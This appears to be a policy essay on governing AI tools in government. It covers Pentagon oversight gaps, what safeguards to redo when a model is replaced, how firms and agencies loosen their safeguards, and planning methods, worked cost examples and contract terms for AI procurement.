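The Pentagon's office for overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The department had 378 known AI uses at the time.

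That ratio overstates the gap somewhat. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 report behind these figures, explains that the central office mainly provides guidance, which the armed services and agencies carry out. But they had trouble too. GAO asked ten of them about one AI use each, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four had not identified the operational risks. The ten cases don't represent the whole department, and GAO collected the answers in the summer of 2025.

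The council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during the gap, Air Force officials building their own oversight struggled to learn what others were doing. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. These delays were already serious before the department began trying to install new models within 30 days.

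### What to redo when the model changes

An organization that replaces its model doesn't have to rebuild its safeguards from nothing. Much of the work carries over, but the results don't.

| Safeguard | What to keep | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The cases, the correct answers and the pass mark | Every run, with new cases for anything the new model can newly do |
| Permissions | The list of actions that always need a person's approval | The decision about what this model may do alone |
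| Monitoring | The logs, the random checks and the people who do them | The error rate that counts as abnormal |
| Staff instructions | Who decides, and how to report a fault | Examples of typical errors and advice on where to look |

Testing takes the most time. An agency might let staff stop checking drafts only when fewer than 1% have a serious fault. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit, it would need to test about 300 cases and find no serious faults. At 40 minutes a case, that is 200 hours, or a week's work for five people, which would fit easily into a supplier's 60 days' notice.

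But a good model can easily fail this test. One with a true fault rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without a fault. The agency should therefore collect far more than 300 cases, or keep the check until the model is much better than the limit requires. Tests of this size also can't rule out rare but serious errors. To show that a fault occurs less than once in 10,000 cases, the agency would need about 30,000 cases without one. For the worst errors, it should therefore rely on limiting what the tool can do.

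Permissions are easy to overlook when a model is replaced because the old ones still work. A model that could only follow one instruction at a time may have had access to the case database and the email system for years without causing trouble. With the same access, its successor may be able to look up an applicant, write a decision and send it. The agency should give the new model the least access it needs and add more as it passes tests.

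Monitoring also needs new settings. Suppose an office rechecks 20 random cases a week and investigates if it finds two or more faults. With a normal fault rate of 1%, it will investigate about once a year. If an update raises the rate to 8%, it will investigate in nearly half of all weeks, so it will probably discover the problem within a month. But if an earlier model had a normal rate of 8%, staff will be used to seeing two faults a week and may ignore them unless someone tells them the standard has changed.

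Staff instructions matter most when the new model is better. A caseworker who has learned that the old tool gets dates wrong will check the dates. If the new one gets dates right but sometimes leaves out a relative, checking the dates will give her false confidence in the rest of the output. Showing staff a few dozen real errors from the tests before launch would help more than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

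The organization can usually keep its appeals procedures and its legal basis for using the data if the tool still does the same job. If the old model is still available, the organization should run it alongside the new one for a few weeks so that staff can go back to it.

### Why adjustable safeguards get weaker

An organization that can change its safeguards as models change can also weaken them when they become inconvenient. Some evidence supports this worry. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it had to meet it, and dropped its pause commitment before it reached the levels that might have required a pause. The EU postponed its duties less than a year before they were due. The Home Office had specialists screen every summary during its pilot, but relied on lighter checks after launch.

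Loosening a safeguard can be reasonable, as when an agency stops checking drafts because 1,000 tests went well. It helps to ask whether the evidence about the risk has changed or only the burden of the safeguard. Anthropic's main stated reasons for version 3.0 were competition, slow government action and the difficulty of measuring risk, none of which made its models safer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. In a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he lists costly steps that the company took for safety, including strong biological safeguards. On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, he announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI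 models to improve safety*). The pause is further evidence for his view, but it was voluntary, so customers and the public can't count on the company to do it again. Buyers also face a risk of delay, since a supplier may decide that its next model isn't safe to sell.

The most common remedy is public disclosure. Anthropic marks every change to its policy and publishes safety goals with target dates. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal almost three months early: an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. That is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result. Williams and Freund suggest firmer commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability level.

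Outside review is hard to arrange. Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that since October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis. The company can still remove confidential details, as it did from METR's November assessment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature while there are no settled ways to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks companies should first publish their evidence so that other researchers can work out a good standard.

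A hospital or ministry has an easier task, because it can measure how often a summary is wrong. It can let any manager tighten a safeguard immediately, but allow loosening only with test results from the current model and approval from someone who isn't responsible for the project's budget or deadline. It also has to give that person enough time and staff to read the results, which the Pentagon has not done for most of its responsible-AI posts.

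## Planning methods that fix review points and triggers in advance

An agency that sets a pass mark before it tests a new model has decided in advance what result would change its plan. It can manage a whole program the same way by agreeing beforehand on *triggers*, which are observable events that start a change of plan. Military and water planners have used triggers for decades because their long-range forecasts are often wrong, and AI planners can borrow three of their methods.

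### Listing what a plan takes for granted

In the late 1980s, researchers at RAND were helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into one likely future, and then the Soviet empire collapsed. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out the method that came of this work. It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

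1. List the important assumptions, meaning those that would force a significant change of plan if they were false.
2. Pick out the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could break before the plan ends.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold (or to fail, if failure would be welcome).
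5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case the assumption fails anyway.

For an AI tool that summarizes case files, the result might look like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model will still be on sale at launch | A shutdown notice | Negotiate longer notice | Keep a second model tested |
| Caseworkers will save 20 minutes a case | Times recorded in a trial | Improve the training | Keep the old process running |
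| The law allows this use of the data | A court case against a similar tool | Settle the legal basis early | Design a version that needs less data |

An assumption is "important" here only if the organization would operate differently were it false. The Army had spent heavily to prepare to fight alongside allies, but its assumption that it would do so was not important, because it would have operated the same way without them. An important assumption was that its long-range weapons would work. Dewar (2002), in a later book also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls important assumptions "load-bearing".

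The RAND team found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, eight of them unstated. To find out what might make them fail, the team asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. Before guessing what the Army's role had become, each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The team used these questions to identify what the experts thought might change. It then held a workshop on four vulnerable assumptions, exploring a future in which each had failed.

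Some of these futures had clear signposts. To see whether enemies were learning to defeat precision weapons, the Army could watch for demonstrations of the technology. It was harder to tell whether the United Nations was taking over America's peacekeeping role, because no single mission would settle it. AI planners also have both clear and unclear signposts. A shutdown notice is easy to recognize, but the agency has to define "AI can now do casework" as a score on its own test cases before it can tell whether that has happened.

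There is little evidence that the method improves results. Army doctrine and personnel planners used it, and Dewar and colleagues called it a success because planners found it useful. They also admitted that nobody can prove a planning method works by following one plan with no competing plan for comparison. But the method takes few resources, since a small team can begin with the plan and the people who wrote it.

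### Testing plans against many futures

In *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, planners first agree on their goals, the plans they could choose and the quantities they are unsure of. They then use computer models to simulate each plan in thousands of possible futures, and statistics to find the conditions in which it fails. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, they repeat this cycle with new or improved plans until they settle on a robust one. A robust plan does well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, though it may be the best in few of them.

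One common measure is *regret*, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. People who disagree about how likely each future is can still agree on a plan with low regret in all of them.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams on the Colorado River, used this method with seven states in a study published in 2012. The planners simulated 23,508 futures up to 2060 and found that deliveries to the downstream states were at risk under two conditions: a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic meters), and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. They then tested plans that would start new projects, such as desalination or water reuse, when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set values. In later simulations, plans with earlier triggers missed the targets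 in fewer futures but could cost more.

The states went ahead with some of the measures that looked worthwhile in most futures, but the simulations had also shown that none of the plans would be enough if the flow declined severely. The method had helped the states agree on what could go wrong, but they still had not agreed on who should go without water. In June 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026) reported that the river was having its worst water year on record and that the states' talks on sharing it were deadlocked. The federal government completed its own plan in August without a deal, according to *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal* (Winslow, 2026).

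In the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), federal analysts still judge each option by how well it meets its goals across many possible water flows, and they identify the flows in which it is likely to fail. The Bureau also warns that planning for one assumed future can lead to unnecessarily expensive or austere decisions if conditions turn out better than assumed.

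### Giving each measure a sell-by date

The third method, adaptive pathways, adds a schedule. As *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes it, planners begin with a measurable target. For each possible measure, they estimate a *sell-by date*, when it will no longer meet the target, under several scenarios. These dates need only be roughly right. Planners then draw a map like a subway map, in which each line is a measure and each station is a point where the organization can change to another. Finally, they choose a preferred route, decide what to monitor, and list what they must do now to keep the later routes open.

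Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores fresh water for much of the country. The target was to keep water shortages to one year in ten. They estimated that the existing policy would meet the target for about 30 years and that small improvements to it would add about ten more. Raising the lake each spring to 1.1 meters above the Dutch reference level would meet the target beyond 2100, but would be expensive and flood shallow areas where wildlife lives. Their plan was to use water more efficiently first and to restrict building around the lake so that the government could still raise the level later.

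Newer model results changed the first date from 30 years to about 50. The original estimates matched a much stricter target of no more than one shortage in 100 years. An agency should therefore settle its target before it argues about dates, although Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes prefer to keep targets vague.

The Dutch government's Delta Programme, which plans flood protection and water supply, included the case in its guide for planners. That shows the method is practical enough to interest officials, but the case was a simplified illustration based partly on expert judgment. Its first deadline is decades away, so nobody knows yet whether the Dutch will act on time.

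Haasnoot and colleagues point out that most measures take time to carry out, so planners have to start before the sell-by date. For example, if a model stays on sale for 12 months and an agency needs four months to replace it, the agency has to start by month eight. A supplier's notice of only 60 days would arrive two months too late to serve as the trigger.

They also warn that some changes are hard to detect. River floods vary so much from year to year that a real trend takes a long time to show, whereas sea level and land use change gradually. An agency that rechecks only a few cases a week has the same difficulty detecting a change in its fault rate, so it should base expensive decisions on a larger test.

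### A worked program

Suppose an agency is considering three plans for an AI system. A capability leap during the program has probability p. Amounts are undiscounted and in millions of pounds.

- The fixed build costs 40 and earns 60, whether or not there is a leap.
- The modular build costs 44 and earns 60. After a leap, the agency can spend 5 more to earn another 20.
- The staged plan spends 6 on a pilot. If there is no leap, the agency then spends 36 to earn 45, less than the other plans because it starts later. After a leap, it spends only 15 to earn 70.

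The average net values are 20 for the fixed build, 16 + 15p for the modular build and 3 + 46p for the staged plan. The modular build has a higher average than the fixed build when p is above about 0.27 (where 15p = 4). The staged plan has a higher average than the modular build when p is above about 0.42 (where 31p = 13).

| Plan | Net, no leap | Net, leap | Average if p = 0.2 | Average if p = 0.35 | Average if p = 0.5 | Worst regret, p from 0.2 to 0.5 |
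|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20 | 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Modular | 16 | 31 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 23.5 | 2.5 |
| Staged | 3 | 49 | 12.2 | 19.1 | 26.0 | 7.8 |

If the agency's experts think p could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, they can't agree on the best plan by comparing averages. They can instead use the last column, which shows the most each plan could fall behind the best plan in that range. The fixed build falls furthest behind when p is 0.5, earning 6 less than the staged plan. The staged plan falls furthest behind when p is 0.2, earning 7.8 less than the fixed build. The modular build is never more than 2.5 behind, so it is the safest choice within this range.

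A planner who uses regret still has to estimate the odds, but a much rougher estimate is enough. Her choice of range for p can still change which plan is best. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst regrets become 29 for the fixed build, 18 for the modular build and 17 for the staged plan, which then becomes the best choice by a narrow margin.

The ranking is also sensitive to cost. Once the modular build costs more than about 45.5, an overrun of only 3.5% on the original 44, it is no longer the best plan at any value of p. At a cost of 46, for example, the fixed build is best up to a p of about 0.37, and the staged plan is best above that. Regret is less sensitive to cost. Over the original range, the modular build has the smallest worst regret until its cost reaches 47.5.

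The example leaves out forced replacements, which favor the modular build. If suppliers withdraw models every 12 to 16 months, the agency will change models about three times in four years. If each change costs £1.4 million more on the fixed build, the modular build pays for itself even without a leap.

It also assumes that the system works. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that it is useless and earns nothing. The fixed build's average then falls from 20 to 8, and the staged plan becomes the best choice when p is above about 0.18, because its pilot limits the loss to 6. But the timing of spending can matter as much as the choice of design, and the agency can also spend the money for the other two plans in stages. Each build could begin with £8 million of preparation and a trial in one office, and stop there if the trial fails. The fixed build would then average 14.4, and the modular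 build would again be the best choice when p is between about 0.27 and 0.40. This assumes that the trial reliably detects failure and doesn't delay the launch.

### The program as a four-year calendar

The table turns the modular build, with its money released in stages, into a calendar.

| Year | Money released | What the agency signs | What it learns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
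| 1 | £8 million | Data agreements and a one-year model contract with optional renewals | Whether staff in one office save time | The national build |
| 2 | £24 million | The build contract | How much work it takes to switch to another supplier's model | The model for launch |
| 3 | £12 million | Training contracts and, three months before launch, the order for a model | The fault rate in live use | The upgrade |
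| 4 | Up to £5 million, only after a leap | A renewal or a contract with a new supplier | Whether the time saved reduces costs | What will replace the system |

The switch in year 2 is a rehearsal in which the agency connects a second supplier's model, runs its test cases and records the hours. If this takes far more work than expected, the £5 million estimate for an upgrade is probably too low, and the agency learns this before it depends on that figure.

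Each change of plan needs a trigger and someone with the authority to act on it. The thresholds here are only examples.

| Trigger | Change of plan | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The trial ends with less than 10 minutes saved per case, or serious faults in more than 4% of summaries | Stop the program | The finance director |
| A new model passes the agency's test for dropping a human check, in two separate rounds | Spend the upgrade money | The program board |
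| The supplier announces a shutdown, or the model has been on sale for eight months | Start testing a replacement | The technical lead, without further approval |
| The market price for the same results falls below half the contract price | Reopen the price | The head of procurement |

A supplier's announcement of a better model isn't on the list, because the agency can't tell from the announcement whether its own work would improve. The upgrade trigger also needs an end date. If the system will run for five years and a leap adds £4 million a year, the £5 million upgrade pays for itself only if at least 15 months of use remain.

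Dewar and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. Planners identify everything that could threaten the plan and recommend actions for leaders to choose from. Planners shouldn't drop an important assumption from the list without a leader's agreement, because doing so also removes a decision the leader might have wanted to make.

A failing pilot usually continues because nobody has to act to keep it going. The agency can reverse this default by ending the pilot's contract, budget and staff access to the tool on the same day. To continue, the team then needs the signature of the finance director, who compares the results with conditions the team wrote before the trial. A result between pass and fail, such as 12 minutes saved when the pass mark is 15, allows one eight-week extension at a price agreed in advance. After that, the team has to propose a new project.

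Staff should also know what they will do next if the pilot stops, because a manager whose job ends with the pilot has a strong incentive to judge its results favorably.

### Contract terms that create the options

Tewari notes that a staged plan is a real option only if it comes with a credible right to stop. A contract can provide that right, but the buyer still has to use it well. The US Navy had options to buy Constellation-class frigates one at a time. GAO found that the Navy used options worth over $3.4 billion to order six ships before finishing the basic design, and in November 2025 the Navy ended work on four of them. A renewal should therefore depend on a result, such as a passed test, as well as a date.

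In the federal plan for the Colorado River, the Interior Department (2026) adopted a ten-year framework for decisions but set detailed operating guidelines only for 2027 and 2028. An AI buyer could similarly sign a four-year framework agreement that settles security, liability and data rights, and order the model one year at a time.

**Short terms with renewals** mean the buyer gives up the discount for a longer contract. Suppose a model service costs £1 million a year on one-year terms or £900,000 a year on a three-year contract. The three-year contract costs £2.7 million in total. Yearly renewals cost £3 million if the buyer stays all three years and £1 million if it leaves after the first. Renewals are cheaper on average if the chance of leaving after the first year is above 15%.

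**An exit fee** can be a better compromise. If the agency can leave the three-year contract after a year for £450,000, a quarter of the remaining £1.8 million, it keeps the discount and pays the fee only if it leaves. This is cheaper than yearly renewals unless the chance of leaving is above about 46%. The contract should state the fee as an amount, because a buyer who has to negotiate it when leaving has little bargaining power.

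A **model substitution** clause lets the agency change models without a new purchasing process. It should require the new model to pass the agency's tests first and bar the supplier from changing the model without the agency's consent. Otherwise, the clause may mainly help the supplier, which could switch to a cheaper model. In the earlier example of a tool that saves £1 million a year, a 143-day gap in service cost about £390,000. If keeping a second supplier's model connected and approved to avoid such a gap costs £100,000 a year, it is worth doing when the chance of the gap is above about one in four each year.

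**Price reopening** is most valuable when prices fall quickly. The earlier contract, which fixed a price for three years, cost £180,000. The agency would pay about £74,000 if it could reset the price to the market rate every year, or about £54,000 if it could do so every six months. In return, the supplier will probably ask for a higher starting price or the right to raise prices as well. The clause should compare prices for the same quality of work, since the newest model may cost more than the old one.

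A right to **data export** costs little to include in a contract and may be impossible to buy later, as FEMA found when it couldn't share its storm-damage results. The agency should be able to export its prompts, logs, staff corrections and test results in a format other software can read. It should also test an export once a year, which takes a few days of staff time, because the right to export doesn't guarantee usable files.

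### What flexibility costs

At a p of 0.35, the modular build in the example is worth only £1.25 million more than the fixed one. If the modular build's extra reviews and contract terms cost more than that in total, the agency should choose the fixed build.

Reviews alone could use up most of the money. If each review takes ten people one week, at £2,000 a person, reviewing the program every six months for four years costs £160,000, while monthly reviews cost £960,000. Frequent reviews also tire people, who start approving papers without reading them. The agency can hold a full review twice a year and rely on triggers for urgent events in between. It should also watch only signposts linked to a vulnerable assumption, which means ignoring most AI news.

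Budget rules are a more serious obstacle. The plan holds back £36 million in the first year and keeps another £5 million for an upgrade that may never happen. In many governments, other programs can claim unspent money. If the agency loses its upgrade money, it has paid £4 million for a modular design that it can't use. At a p of 0.35, a 24% chance of losing that money is enough to make the fixed build the better choice. The agency should get written agreement that it can carry the money forward, or have the finance ministry hold the money and release it when the trigger occurs. If neither is possible, the agency should probably not pay extra for the modular design, unless forced replacements alone would justify the cost.

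The most common failure may be that people see a trigger occur and do nothing. The Army had soldiers' complaints about its headset and still bought nearly 10,000. People can also argue that a trigger hasn't occurred, or change the threshold as it approaches, as Anthropic did with its AI research threshold. Clear measurements make this harder, and so does a rule that spending stops unless someone signs to continue. But such a rule can't bind people with more power than the agency. Congress made the Navy keep cruisers it wanted to retire, and a minister could likewise keep a failed pilot going. If the agency has written down its trigger, the minister at least has to overrule it openly and give a reason.
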